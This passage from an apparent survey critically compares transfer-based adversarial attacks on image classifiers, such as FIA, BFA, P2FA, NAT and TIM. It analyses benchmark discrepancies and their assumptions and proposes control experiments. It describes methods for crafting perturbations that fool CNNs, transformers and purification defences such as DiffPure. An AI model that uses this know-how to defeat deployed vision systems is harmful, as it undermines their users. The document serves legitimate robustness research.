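In Zhao and colleagues' results, FIA looks like one of the best attacks that use an unmodified surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it hardly improves on momentum, and it does worse than momentum on ViT. Both studies use the same surrogate architecture and budget, but Zhao and colleagues use VGG-19 as the VGG target, while Wang and colleagues use VGG-16.

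| Target | MI-FGSM, Zhao and colleagues | FIA, Zhao and colleagues | MI-FGSM, Wang and colleagues | FIA, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 78.1% | 97.1% | 57.9% | 71.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.8% | 88.4% | 37.4% | 40.2% |
| ViT | 31.4% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 12.6% |

The gap extends beyond transformers to Inception-v3, where FIA leads MI-FGSM by almost 33 points in one evaluation and by less than 3 in the other.

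The number of steps and the use of momentum are obvious possible explanations for the different results. Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps, presumably without momentum, while Wang and colleagues ran it for ten steps with momentum. But the original experiments also used ten steps with momentum, and FIA raised success on Inception-v3 from 57.2% to 85.3% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Ten steps with momentum can therefore be enough, at least on a closely related surrogate.

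RPA's scores also suggest that something specific to FIA lowers its results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. RPA was tested there under the same general settings and differs from FIA mainly in its masks, yet it reaches 76.3% on Inception-v3 and 35.9% on ViT. If the masks alone explained the difference, masking patches instead of pixels would add 36 points on Inception-v3, more than FIA's whole lead over MI-FGSM in the other evaluation.

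The pretrained weights may explain part of the difference. Neither group says in its description of the models which weights it used, and training choices can change transfer greatly, as the CutMix experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. A less suitable surrogate would help explain why MI-FGSM also scores lower in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But between the two evaluations, MI-FGSM loses 17 points on ViT and FIA loses 49, so the weights would have to hurt FIA far more. The benchmark's weights don't prevent this kind of attack from working, since RPA does well there on the same surrogate architecture.

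That makes the layer the most likely single cause. Zhao and colleagues attacked conv3_x after finding that it worked best. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their software for each attack's settings. If that software attacks a later stage of ResNet-50, it would produce results much like those they report, with 98.0% success on the surrogate and poor transfer. The surrogate score alone can't confirm this, because FIA also fooled ResNet-152 on 99.5% of images when it attacked the second stage.

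A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running FIA for 10 and 50 steps, with and without momentum, at each of ResNet-50's four stages and on both sets of weights. If FIA still scored about 12.6% on ViT from conv3_x with the weights that Wang and colleagues used, the layer would not be the cause, and the next things to check would be the masks or the weights.

Wang and colleagues conclude that refined feature weights consistently outperform FIA's, and they rank later feature attacks such as BFA and P2FA far above FIA. If their FIA baseline is too low, those attacks may still be better, but by a much smaller margin than in the benchmark.

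## Do models share the critical features that these attacks destroy?

FIA, NAA and later attacks of this kind rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Most models depend on some common features to classify an image.
2. Importance scores computed on the surrogate pick out those features.
3. The attack can remove them within the perturbation budget.
4. A target model gives a wrong label once those features are gone.

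If all four premises hold, the adversarial example transfers. But it can also transfer when some of them fail, so a high success rate is weak evidence for the whole argument. Researchers who propose these attacks tend to state the premises without testing them. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that different networks share critical features. In the FIA paper, Wang, Guo and colleagues claim that the link between their averaged gradients and the object is the same across models, but they average gradients only from the surrogate.

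### Common features

Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, tried to measure the overlap directly. They passed the same images through two ImageNet-trained CNNs, a surrogate and a target, and collected each network's feature vectors from just before the classification layers. They then used UMAP, a technique for representing high-dimensional points in fewer dimensions, to build a map from the surrogate's vectors, and placed the target's vectors on the same map. If the two networks represent the images similarly, the two clouds of points should overlap.

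Their measure of overlap is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of points, A and B:

$$H(A,B) = \max\left\{\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\|a-b\|,\; \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\|a-b\|\right\}.$$

The measure is the largest distance from any point to the nearest point in the other set, divided by the size of the map. It ranges from 0, when the two sets coincide, to 1. With ResNet v2 as the surrogate and MobileNet v3 as the target, it was 0.09 for synthetic pictures of objects, 0.12 for pictures of clothing and 0.22 for aerial photographs.

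Across five CNNs, greater overlap went with more successful FGSM attacks, with a correlation of 0.56. This is evidence for common features, but not strong evidence. The correlation accounts for about 31% of the variance, while gradient similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the models and images were different. Five networks also give only 20 ordered pairs, and each network appears in eight of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

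The Hausdorff distance itself adds noise because a single point can determine it. If the surrogate's points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the target's at 0, 1 and 5, two of the three coincide, but the distance is 3, or 0.6 after dividing by the line's length of 5. The measurement also covers features in general, not specifically the critical ones. Two networks could represent images very similarly and still base their decisions on different parts of that representation.

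Classifiers that don't learn their features provide further evidence. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used a VGG-16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 to make FGSM and multi-step adversarial examples, then tested them on classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a greyscale image into small cells and counts how often the brightness changes in each direction. Their basic version enlarges each image to 64 by 64 pixels and uses 64 cells with six directions each, which gives the classifier 384 numbers. The classifiers included nearest neighbours, a decision tree, two support vector machines and a small neural network. All of them lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy.

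This is weak evidence that HOG and VGG-16, which have little else in common, rely on the same features, because the HOG classifiers were poor. In cross-validation, the four classical ones labelled only 23% to 41% of clean images correctly, so they can hardly depend on the features that let VGG-16 reach 89%. Hsain and colleagues also trained the final classifiers on the full set of clean images and attacked those same images. A nearest-neighbour classifier does well on images it has stored, and any disturbance would remove some of that advantage. Measuring how much of the lost accuracy is adversarial would require a comparison with random noise of the same size.

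FGSM did more damage than the multi-step attack in every test on a classical classifier. Hsain and colleagues interpret this as overfitting by the iterated attack. Perturbation size could equally explain it, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget and so changes more edges. The HOG results best support the modest claim that perturbations made on a CNN disturb edges and fine texture, which many classifiers use.

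Targeted attacks are a stricter test of whether models share features. An untargeted attack can succeed by causing any error, but a targeted attack has to produce features that both models associate with one chosen label. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports targeted tests of a method that combines feature dropping with cropped images. When the adversarial examples were made on ResNet-50, the best success rate on VGG-16 was 88.3%. When they were made on VGG-16, the best success rate on ResNet-50 was 20.3%, although the same method reached 86.8% on VGG-19.

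Shared features alone can't explain the 68-point difference between the two directions, because ResNet-50 and VGG-16 share the same features whichever model the attack starts from. VGG-16's gradient may be a poor guide to those features, or more of them may have to change before ResNet-50 gives the chosen label.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Attacks made on CNNs do much worse on transformers, which challenges the idea that models share critical features. Hsain and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mahmood and colleagues, which found that attacks transfer well within an architectural family but poorly between families. In the more recent *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained networks to generate perturbations against a middle layer of VGG-16. With a perturbation budget of 10, one generator changed the predicted label on 84.0% of images across 16 CNNs but on only 25.0% across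 seven transformers.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same gap. On average, adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50 with the momentum attack fool the other three CNNs on 49.6% of images and the four transformers on 22.8%. The corresponding figures for RPA, which weights features by their gradients on patch-masked images, are 82.7% and 52.2%.

A gap like this may arise because transformers use different features or because they are simply harder to fool. Making the adversarial examples on a transformer instead can separate these explanations. If the families use different features, those examples should work better on other transformers than on CNNs. The averages below come from the same benchmark, for attacks made on ViT. The CNNs are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the other transformers are PiT, Visformer and Swin.

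| Attack made on ViT | Four CNNs | Three other transformers |
|---|---|---|
| PNAPA | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| VDC | 63.9% | 68.7% |
| TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| FPR | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| ATT | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| LL2S | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Attack success hardly depends here on whether the target is a transformer, like the surrogate, or a CNN. ATT and VDC do about 5 points better on transformers, FPR does 9 points better on CNNs, and the other three attacks are nearly level. If transformers are harder to fool in general, that could mask some advantage in attacking the surrogate's own family. Still, an attack that fools four CNNs on 84% of images crafted on a transformer must be changing something that both kinds of model use.

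The experiments reported for the skip gradient method gave similar evidence. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B with the plain iterated attack transferred about equally badly to VGG-16 and to the transformer ConViT-B. ViT-B seems to be a poor surrogate for every target, including other transformers, unless the attack is designed for it.

Running one attack on several surrogates from each family, and testing every surrogate against the same targets, would settle the question. One could then subtract each surrogate's general strength and each target's general weakness and see whether attacks still transfer better than expected between models of the same family. The experiment should include transformers and CNNs trained with the same recipe, because otherwise a difference in augmentation or training data could look like a difference in architecture.

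Models may also attend to different regions of an image. Some input augmentations, such as BSR and DeCoWA, are based on this assumption and rearrange or warp the image so that the gradient covers more of it. Xu and colleagues accept that models focus on different features but say that the main ones are consistent. They take this claim from the paper on the attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) and don't measure it themselves.

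ATA tests this indirectly. It perturbs images to change the surrogate's Grad-CAM heatmap, so it should transfer well if other models use the same regions. In the benchmark, it fools VGG-16 on 35.8% of images and ViT on 7.6%, almost the same as plain I-FGSM (36.5% and 7.5%). The models may use different regions, or they may use the same ones and changing the heatmap may do little damage to the features there. Comparing the heatmaps of many models directly would therefore be more useful than another attack.

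### Importance on the surrogate and on the target

Models can share features without giving them the same importance. Suppose the surrogate has importances (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), as in the three-neuron example, and the target has the same neurons and activations but importances (0.1, −0.3, 0.6). The table shows how the same two changes, A and B, affect each model.

| | Activations | Score on the surrogate | Score on the target |
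|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 3) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Change A | (2, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Change B | (1, 2, 3) | 0.3 | 1.3 |

FIA chooses B, which removes three quarters of the surrogate's score but less than a quarter of the target's. A would have removed more than two thirds of the target's. The two models here have the same features counting for the label and the same features counting against it. FIA chooses the wrong change only because the models differ in how much each feature counts.

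B still lowers the target's score by 0.4, and 0.3 of that comes from raising the second neuron, to which both models give the same importance. An attack can therefore transfer through a small area of agreement even when most of the surrogate's weights are misleading. Real feature attacks may transfer in much the same way.

The example assumes matching neurons, which real networks don't have. The hundredth channel of ResNet-50 has no counterpart in ViT, so researchers can't compare two lists of importances directly, but they can compare their effects on the pixels. FIA's weighted score has a gradient with respect to the image, and so does the target's own loss. If FIA's weights pick out shared features, the direction that lowers FIA's score and the direction that raises the target's loss should have a higher cosine similarity than the two models' ordinary gradients do. Researchers could measure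 this on any pair of models without running an attack.

According to Wang and colleagues, the black-box feature-driven attack (BFA) is designed to suppress features specific to the surrogate ("white-box" features) and strengthen transferable ("black-box") ones. It first runs an ordinary iterated attack on the surrogate, then computes the feature weights from the intermediate images. It also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative weights differently.

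The reasoning is presumably that an ordinary attack first damages the features that are easiest to damage on the surrogate, many of which are specific to it. Features that still support the correct label on a half-finished adversarial example have survived this damage, so they are more likely to be used by other models.

In the three-neuron example, suppose the surrogate's importances are (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) at the start of the ordinary attack, (0.2, −0.3, 0.5) halfway through and (0.1, −0.3, 0.6) near the end. The surrogate comes to depend less on the first neuron and more on the third. Their average is (0.3, −0.3, 0.4). With these averages as weights, A lowers the score by 0.8 and B by 0.6, so the attack now chooses A, which works better against the target.

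These numbers were chosen to make the idea work. In a real network, the feature that takes over when the first one fails could be just as specific to the surrogate. As Wang and colleagues describe it, BFA takes all its intermediate images from the surrogate, so the name "black-box feature" assumes that other models share the feature without testing it on a second model.

BFA does transfer well, with the highest average among the feature attacks in the benchmark (71.6%, including the surrogate). Other ways of computing the weights also improve on FIA's average of 38.6%. FMAA, which updates FIA's weights repeatedly and accumulates them with momentum, reaches 48.6%. DANAA, which replaces NAA's straight path from a black image with a curved one, reaches 56.6%, compared with 40.5% for NAA. RPA reaches 59.5%.

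FIA's score in this benchmark may be too low, for the reasons given earlier, and its printed average is below the 41.0% average of its thirteen scores. But the spread from FMAA to BFA doesn't depend on FIA's score, and it shows that the choice of weights matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues attribute BFA's result to its separation of positive and negative factors. This is hard to reconcile with the NAA experiments, in which treating positive and negative neurons equally worked best. BFA changes both the weights and the loss, and the benchmark doesn't test either change alone.

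### Removing the features within the budget

Even with the right weights, a feature attack has to change the features by altering pixels, and Liu and colleagues argue that existing attacks do this inefficiently. They report a theoretical result that the attack's many pixel steps are essentially equivalent to one step in feature space along the direction of feature importance.

FIA's loss shows where such a result could come from. Because its weights $w$ stay fixed, its derivative with respect to the feature map $f$ is always $w$. If an attack could change the features directly, T steps of size η would give

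$$f - \eta w - \eta w - \dots - \eta w = f - T\eta\, w,$$

which is the same as one step of size Tη. The gradient with respect to the pixels does change from step to step, because the layers below respond differently as the image changes. But every pixel step still pushes the features in the same direction.

A fixed direction is wasteful if the classifier has a second feature to rely on. Suppose the importances are (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) until the attack has lowered the first activation from 2 to 1, and (0.1, −0.3, 0.6) after that. Lowering the first activation by another unit then gains only 0.1, while lowering the third by the same amount gains 0.6. FIA still pushes hardest on the first because it computed its weights at the start.

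Liu and colleagues' attack, P2FA, changes the features directly in several steps, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the altered features. P2FA presumably updates the importances between steps, because otherwise the repeated steps could do no more than one long step.

The last stage is hard because a feature map that an attack has edited freely may not correspond to any image, let alone one within 16 units of the original at every pixel. The attack can only search for an allowed image whose features come close. Evaluations should therefore report how much of the planned damage remains after this stage, both on the surrogate and on other models.

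P2FA fools ResNet-50 on every image, VGG-16 on 97.9% and MobileNet-v2 on 97.6%, beating BFA on all three. BFA does better on ViT (52.7% against 43.7%), PiT (73.2% against 64.9%) and the denoising defence HGD (78.0% against 66.3%). P2FA seems to do more damage to the features that ResNet-50 shares with other CNNs, while BFA seems to give more weight to features shared by a wider range of models, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to be sure.

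Neither BFA nor P2FA does much better than plain I-FGSM against the adversarially trained model. BFA fools it on 44.6% of images and P2FA on 43.9%, compared with 39.7% for I-FGSM. Either this model relies on features that ResNet-50 doesn't use, or a perturbation budget of 16 is too small to remove the features they share. The second explanation is plausible, since adversarial training teaches a model to prefer features that small changes can't destroy.

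Nakka and Alahi examined which of the surrogate's features change under LTP, an attack that trains a generator to move a middle layer's feature map as far as possible from its original value. Of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of VGG-16, one changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 (83%) were largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to circular textures, and the adversarial images had nearly the same circular patterns on them whatever the original image showed.

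This doesn't fit well with the idea that the attack destroys an object's features. The pattern on the image matches what the disturbed channels respond to, so the attack is probably activating those channels. After a ReLU, an activation can't fall below zero but can rise a long way, so a loss that rewards distance is easier to satisfy by adding a strong feature than by removing weak ones. The target model may then err because it detects circles everywhere, even though the dog's features are still present.

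A narrow attack can also transfer well. LTP averages 75.1% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, more than either BFA or P2FA. (Its score is slightly higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which leaves some doubt about which surrogate its generator learned from.) If the generator in the benchmark behaves like the one that Nakka and Alahi examined, LTP doesn't succeed by removing most of what the classifier uses.

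Nakka and Alahi conclude that attacks should disturb a broader range of channels. Their method, NAT, does this with many separate generators, each trained to change one channel:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \|f_k^{\,j}(x^{adv}) - f_k^{\,j}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $j$ is the channel. They gave each of the 512 generators 15 minutes of training on about 3% of ImageNet, ranked them by how well they fooled a held-out DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 in full. The top generator alone fooled the 16 CNNs on 84.0% of images, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On the seven transformers it reached 25.0%, against 18.9% for the best earlier method.

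The best single generator targets one channel, fewer than LTP mainly disturbs. This suggests that some channels are much better to attack than others and that LTP happens to settle on mediocre ones, rather than that it disturbs too few. The ranking also gives NAT a large advantage, because it picks the best of 512 attempts. Nakka and Alahi report that NAT still beats the earlier methods when the surrogate is used for the ranking, which removes the need for a held-out model but not the advantage of many attempts. A fair control would train LTP many times and keep its best generator too.

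The variety of generators does help when the attacker can try several adversarial versions of an image. If success means that at least one version works, ten generators fool the CNNs on 93.9% of images and the transformers on 44.9%, and all 40 reach 96.2% and 53.5%. For nearly every image, the CNNs therefore have some weak channel that a generator can exploit, but all 40 generators fail against the transformers on almost half of the images. These figures aren't comparable with the others because a pure transfer attack doesn't try several versions on the target.

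Xu and colleagues found that targeted examples transferred badly when they raised a few features of the chosen class very strongly, which seems to contradict NAT's success. They compared the outputs of the last block of a ResNet-18 for examples made by four methods. As transfer improved, the outputs became more even, with their variance falling from 54.5 for the least transferable examples to 7.1 for the most transferable.

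They switch off channels while computing the gradient, preferring those with the largest average activation, so that the attack can't keep relying on the same few. Together with the cropped images, this raised the success rate from 33.5% to 81.5% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Both findings can be right if the effect of concentrating on one channel depends on the layer. A channel for circular texture in the middle of a CNN probably has a near equivalent in most other CNNs, so concentrating on it wouldn't hurt transfer. It would hurt transfer at the end of the network, where a channel is trained to work with one model's final weights.

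### From lost features to wrong labels

Feature attacks sometimes fail even on the surrogate, where differences between models in their features or the importance of those features can't be the cause. For example, NAA fails on 15.3% of images on ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. In those cases, either the attack left the important features in place or removing them wasn't enough.

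A second reason for doubt is that some attacks change intermediate features without trying to destroy anything. They keep the ordinary classification loss and vary the features during the attack:

- **FAUG** adds random noise to the surrogate's feature maps, which makes the gradients more diverse.
- **DHF** randomly adjusts features in the later layers and mixes them with the features of the clean image.
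- **ILPD** mixes the features of the adversarial image with those of the clean image, which weakens the change that the attack has made in the middle of the network.

If these do as well as attacks that suppress important features, destroying those features may not be what makes the attacks transfer. The table gives their results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last three columns exclude ResNet-50.

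| Attack | Printed average | All 12 targets | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| FAUG | 49.2% | 45.4% | 64.1% | 39.6% |
| DHF | 49.4% | 45.2% | 65.4% | 40.5% |
| RPA | 59.5% | 57.3% | 82.7% | 52.2% |
| ILPD | 63.3% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 60.6% |
| P2FA | 69.3% | 66.8% | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% | 90.4% | 73.5% |

FAUG and DHF each gain about 12 points over momentum on the twelve targets without choosing any feature to attack. ILPD gains more than 26 and beats RPA, mostly on transformers. P2FA and BFA are still ahead, so suppressing selected features may well help further. But attacks that only vary the features also achieve a large part of P2FA and BFA's improvement over momentum.

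A permutation attack supports this from a different direction. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (2025) rearranges the surrogate's features instead of suppressing them. With a budget of 8, one version raised MI-FGSM's success rate by 20 points on average across 14 targets, for example from 31.6% to 57.6% on ResNet-152. (Its score on Inception-v3 is identical to that of a different attack in the next row of the table, so that figure may be a copying error.)

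ILPD is less of an outsider than it looks, however. With a mixing factor γ, the later layers receive

$$\tilde f = f_k(x) + \gamma\left[f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\right].$$

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary attack. As γ shrinks, the later layers receive something ever closer to the clean features, and their gradient approaches its value for the clean image. In the limit it stays the same at every step. The attack then pushes the features along a fixed set of weights, just as FIA does, with the raw gradient in place of the average over masked copies. (The factor γ also shrinks the gradient that reaches the pixels, but the momentum rule divides by the gradient's size, so this has no effect.)

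ILPD therefore lies somewhere between an ordinary attack and a feature attack. Its success suggests that feature attacks may transfer partly because they stop the later layers from changing the attack's direction with every small change in the features. Those layers are supposed to contain the most model-specific information. This doesn't show that suppressing features is unnecessary.

The gains may also come from random masking. FIA and RPA both average gradients over masked images, and averaging helps even attacks without a feature loss. The closest comparison in the benchmark is MaskBlock, which masks blocks of the image but keeps the ordinary loss, and it averages only 41.8%. Masking alone therefore seems to help little, though MaskBlock uses a fixed pattern of blocks and RPA uses random patches of several sizes. BFA takes its weights from intermediate images and still outperforms RPA,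 so masks can't be essential to this kind of attack.

The choice of layer can't explain everything either. In the FIA experiments, losses on the same layer gave very different results depending on their weights. But this ablation compares feature losses only with one another, not with an attack that varies the features at that layer and keeps the ordinary loss.

None of these comparisons settles what causes the gains. A fairly simple set of attacks could do so, all on one surrogate, at one layer, with one set of masks and the same number of gradients:

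- FIA as it is;
- FIA with its weights shuffled among the activations, which keeps their sizes but not their meaning;
- ILPD at the same layer, with several values of γ;
- an ordinary attack that averages its gradient over the masked images.

If FIA transferred as well with shuffled weights as with the real ones, feature importance would not explain its transferability. If ILPD with a small γ matched FIA, the benefit would come mainly from holding the later layers' gradient fixed. If the ordinary attack on masked images matched FIA, the masks would be enough to explain the benefit.

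Even if FIA's weights clearly performed best, that result wouldn't show what happens inside the target model. Researchers could test this directly by running the target on an adversarial example, replacing the activations most important to the target with their values from the clean image, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. If this restored the correct label much more often than replacing the same number of randomly chosen activations, the damage to those features would be the cause of the error. The number replaced has to be small because, in a network without connections around that layer, replacing the whole layer would always restore the clean prediction. Restoring only the activations that the attack lowered, and then only those it raised, would show whether the target erred because the dog's features were gone or because the attack had covered the dog in circles.

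## How these methods compare with input augmentation

Feature attacks look for what models have in common by examining the surrogate's layers. Input augmentation leaves the layers alone and alters the image. At each step the attack draws N random transformations of the current image and follows the average gradient

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^{\top}\,\nabla L(T_n(x_t)),$$

where $T_n$ is a transformation and $J_n$ is its derivative. The surrogate's gradient belongs to the transformed image, and multiplying by $J_n^{\top}$ carries it back to the original pixels. If a copy is half as wide, for example, each of its pixels passes its gradient back to the original pixels it came from. The attack then usually takes an ordinary momentum step.

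Input augmentation comes from data augmentation, where training on flipped and cropped photographs makes a classifier less sensitive to such changes. Zhao and colleagues note that a transformation should preserve the image's label, meaning that the altered copies still show the same thing.

### Seven transformations and what they assume

Each attack implies an assumption about how other models differ from the surrogate. Wang and colleagues explain the reasoning behind BSR and DeCoWA, and the OPS paper explains the reasoning behind OPS. For the first four methods, the last column gives the assumption that the transformation seems to imply.

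| Attack | What happens to the image | View of other models |
|---|---|---|
| DIM, diverse inputs | Random resizing, then padding to a fixed size | They use similar features at slightly different sizes and positions |
| TIM, translation invariance | Small shifts | The regions that matter to them lie slightly to one side |
| SIM, scale invariance | Several copies with lower pixel values | They respond to patterns more than to brightness |
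| Admix | A faint image of another class on top | Their boundaries with other classes lie elsewhere |
| BSR, block shuffle and rotation | Blocks change places and rotate slightly | They attend to different parts of the image |
| DeCoWA, constrained warping | Elastic stretching within limits | They attend to different local details |
| OPS, operators and perturbations | Random chains of transformations plus random noise | They behave like the surrogate with a disturbed input |

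SIM relies on the observation that the surrogate's loss changes little when all pixel values shrink by the same factor. Admix keeps the label because the added image makes up only a small part of the mixture. BSR and DeCoWA change the image locally, which Wang and colleagues consider more effective than transforming it as a whole.

All seven have the weakness that every copy still passes through the same surrogate. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that augmentation has had limited success because it neglects the differences between models. They propose FAUG, which adds noise to the feature maps instead. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, FAUG did no better than DIM, which resizes the image (45.4% against 45.6% over the 12 targets).

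OPS has the most elaborate justification. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, treat each classifier as a point in a space of functions. With $F(h)$ as classifier h's average loss over all images, the distance between two classifiers is

$$d(h_1, h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)|.$$

Every good classifier has a low average loss, so every good target is close to the surrogate. An attack that works on the surrogate's neighbours should therefore also work on the target. The paper creates these neighbours by transforming the surrogate's input.

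The distance is too weak to support that conclusion, because two classifiers with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if they fail on completely different images and their gradients are perpendicular. A small distance is therefore no reason to expect one adversarial example to fool both. OPS may still work well, but for the same reasons as any other augmentation.

OPS draws five random perturbations per step, with radii from half the budget to three times the budget (8 to 48 units). It combines each with five operators, which can be common training augmentations, SIM's scaling, DIM's resizing or chains of up to four of these. Including the gradient of the unaltered image, OPS computes 26 gradients per step, or 260 over ten steps.

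L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), also selects operations from a pool, but it adjusts each operation's selection probability during the attack.

### Perspective and mixtures of transformations

The newest augmentation here, from *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, August 2026), distorts the image as if the camera had moved. The attack, PIA, randomly moves the four corners by up to 30% of the image's width and height and stretches the image to fit.

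Attacks transferred better when the corners could move more freely. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on seven other models was 69.9% when all corners moved together, which is just a shift. It rose to 71.7% when the result had to be a rectangle, 73.6% for a parallelogram and 77.9% for four independent corners. Independent corners almost never form a simpler shape by chance, so PIA mixes all four kinds of movement, which raised the average to 80.5%.

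Giving a transformation more freedom does not always improve transfer. On the transformer ConViT, perspective changes reached a 49.3% attack success rate, while unconstrained elastic warping reached only 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that warping disrupts the gradient by destroying the object's geometry. However, the lack of limits seems to do more harm than the warping itself, because DeCoWA, which limits its warping, scored 41.1% on the same target in their main results, about the same as the best parallelogram-type transformation (41.3%).

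PIA-Mix uses PIA for half of its 20 copies and SID for the rest. SID, apparently the attack from *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), resizes the image to several scales, places it at random positions and blends parts of the results. The mixture reached 83.5%, compared with 80.5% for PIA and 79.7% for SID. All three use the same number of copies, so the gain comes from mixing the two methods. Adding two more methods did not improve the result further.

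### How TIM's shifts become a blur

TIM starts as an augmentation and ends as a change to the gradient. Let $T_s$ shift the image by s pixels, and let $w_s$ be the weight of that shift. Ignoring the image's edges, the gradient of the weighted loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_s w_s L(T_s x) = \sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,\nabla L(T_s x),$$

where $T_{-s}$ moves each gradient back into place. Computing this exactly takes one gradient per shift, or 225 for all shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction. TIM avoids the cost by assuming that

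$$\nabla L(T_s x) \approx \nabla L(x).$$

The sum then becomes

$$\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,\nabla L(x) = W * \nabla L(x),$$

which is a convolution of one gradient with the kernel W that the weights form. TIM uses a Gaussian kernel, so in practice it blurs the gradient before taking the sign.

TIM's approximation requires the gradient to stay in place when the image shifts, which doesn't follow from translation invariance. If shifting the image left the loss unchanged for every image, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting the gradient back would then restore the original, and averaging would change nothing.

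For example, a row of five pixels might have gradient (0, 0, 4, 0, 0), with weights of ¼ for a shift of one pixel left, ½ for no shift and ¼ for a shift of one pixel right.

| | Gradient after a shift to the right | The same, moved back | Average over the three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact invariance | (0, 0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) |
| TIM's approximation | (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) |

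After the sign operation, the exact average changes one pixel and the blurred average changes three, all in the same direction. Blurring can also flip the sign of a pixel's gradient. If the gradients on either side are both 3, a gradient of −1 becomes ¼ × 3 − ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1. TIM's perturbations are therefore smoother, with fewer isolated dots.

Real CNNs fall between the two rows because their layers skip positions and treat the borders differently. The results suggest that shifting and blurring are different attacks. Zhao and colleagues presumably shifted the images, since they gave TIM five random copies per step. In their tests, success rose from 79.6% to 96.9% on DenseNet-121, but only from 13.1% to 16.1% on DiffPure. Wang and colleagues describe the blurred version. In their benchmark, adding TIM to momentum lowered success on the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 19.0% and raised it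 on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%.

DiffPure adds fine-grained random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Zhao and colleagues say this makes it poor at removing smooth perturbations, which would explain why blurring helps against it. The patch-wise PI-FGSM, which also spreads changes over neighbouring pixels, shows a similar pattern, scoring 38.3% on DiffPure and 20.6% on Swin.

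In Liang and colleagues' tests on seven targets, PIA restricted to pure shifts averages 69.9%, compared with 49.0% for TIM and 42.3% for plain momentum. The restricted PIA uses 20 copies and much larger shifts, so TIM's approximation can't account for the whole gap between the two.

### A thin boundary between the families

Adding noise is also a transformation. With $T_n(x) = x + r_n$, the derivative $J_n$ is the identity, and the augmentation formula becomes the neighbourhood average that variance tuning uses. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues can therefore both be right, even though they put variance tuning in different families.

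The treatment of SIM and momentum integrated gradients (MIG) is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues class MIG as a gradient method because it replaces the ordinary gradient with an integrated one. If the path of integration starts from a black image, the usual choice, the integrated gradient for pixel i is

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha.$$

Pixel values are never negative, so the factor $x_i$ doesn't change the sign. The rest of the expression is the average gradient over darkened copies of the image, which SIM also computes. The two attacks differ mainly in how dark the copies are and how much weight each copy gets. Both average 47.9% in the benchmark, and their scores differ by at most 1.2 percentage points on any target.

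The benchmark also classifies Foolmix as a gradient method and Admix as augmentation, although both blend other content into the image. Foolmix blends in random blocks of pixels, and Admix blends in another photograph.

Feature attacks overlap with augmentation too. FIA's random masking transforms the input, just as resizing does, but FIA averages over the masked copies only once, to set its feature weights. An augmentation attack transforms the current image again at every step and keeps the classification loss.

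Some attacks belong in two families at once. OPS combines random noise, as in variance tuning, with DIM's and SIM's transformations. The local perturbation augmentation attack (LPAA), from Mi, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, masks the perturbation δ instead of the image and enlarges what is left:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla L(x + \beta\,\delta_t \odot M_n).$$

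Each of the 20 masks $M_n$ used per step removes 95% of the perturbation, and the rest is multiplied by β = 35. A pixel that the attack has changed by 8 units is therefore unchanged in most copies, but changes by 280 in about one copy out of 20, which is more than the full range from black to white. On average over many masks, the perturbation is 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 times its actual size. LPAA combines masking, random neighbours and a look-ahead. Mi and colleagues call it augmentation in the title and a neighbourhood sampling strategy in the text, and both descriptions fit.

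### Equal numbers of copies

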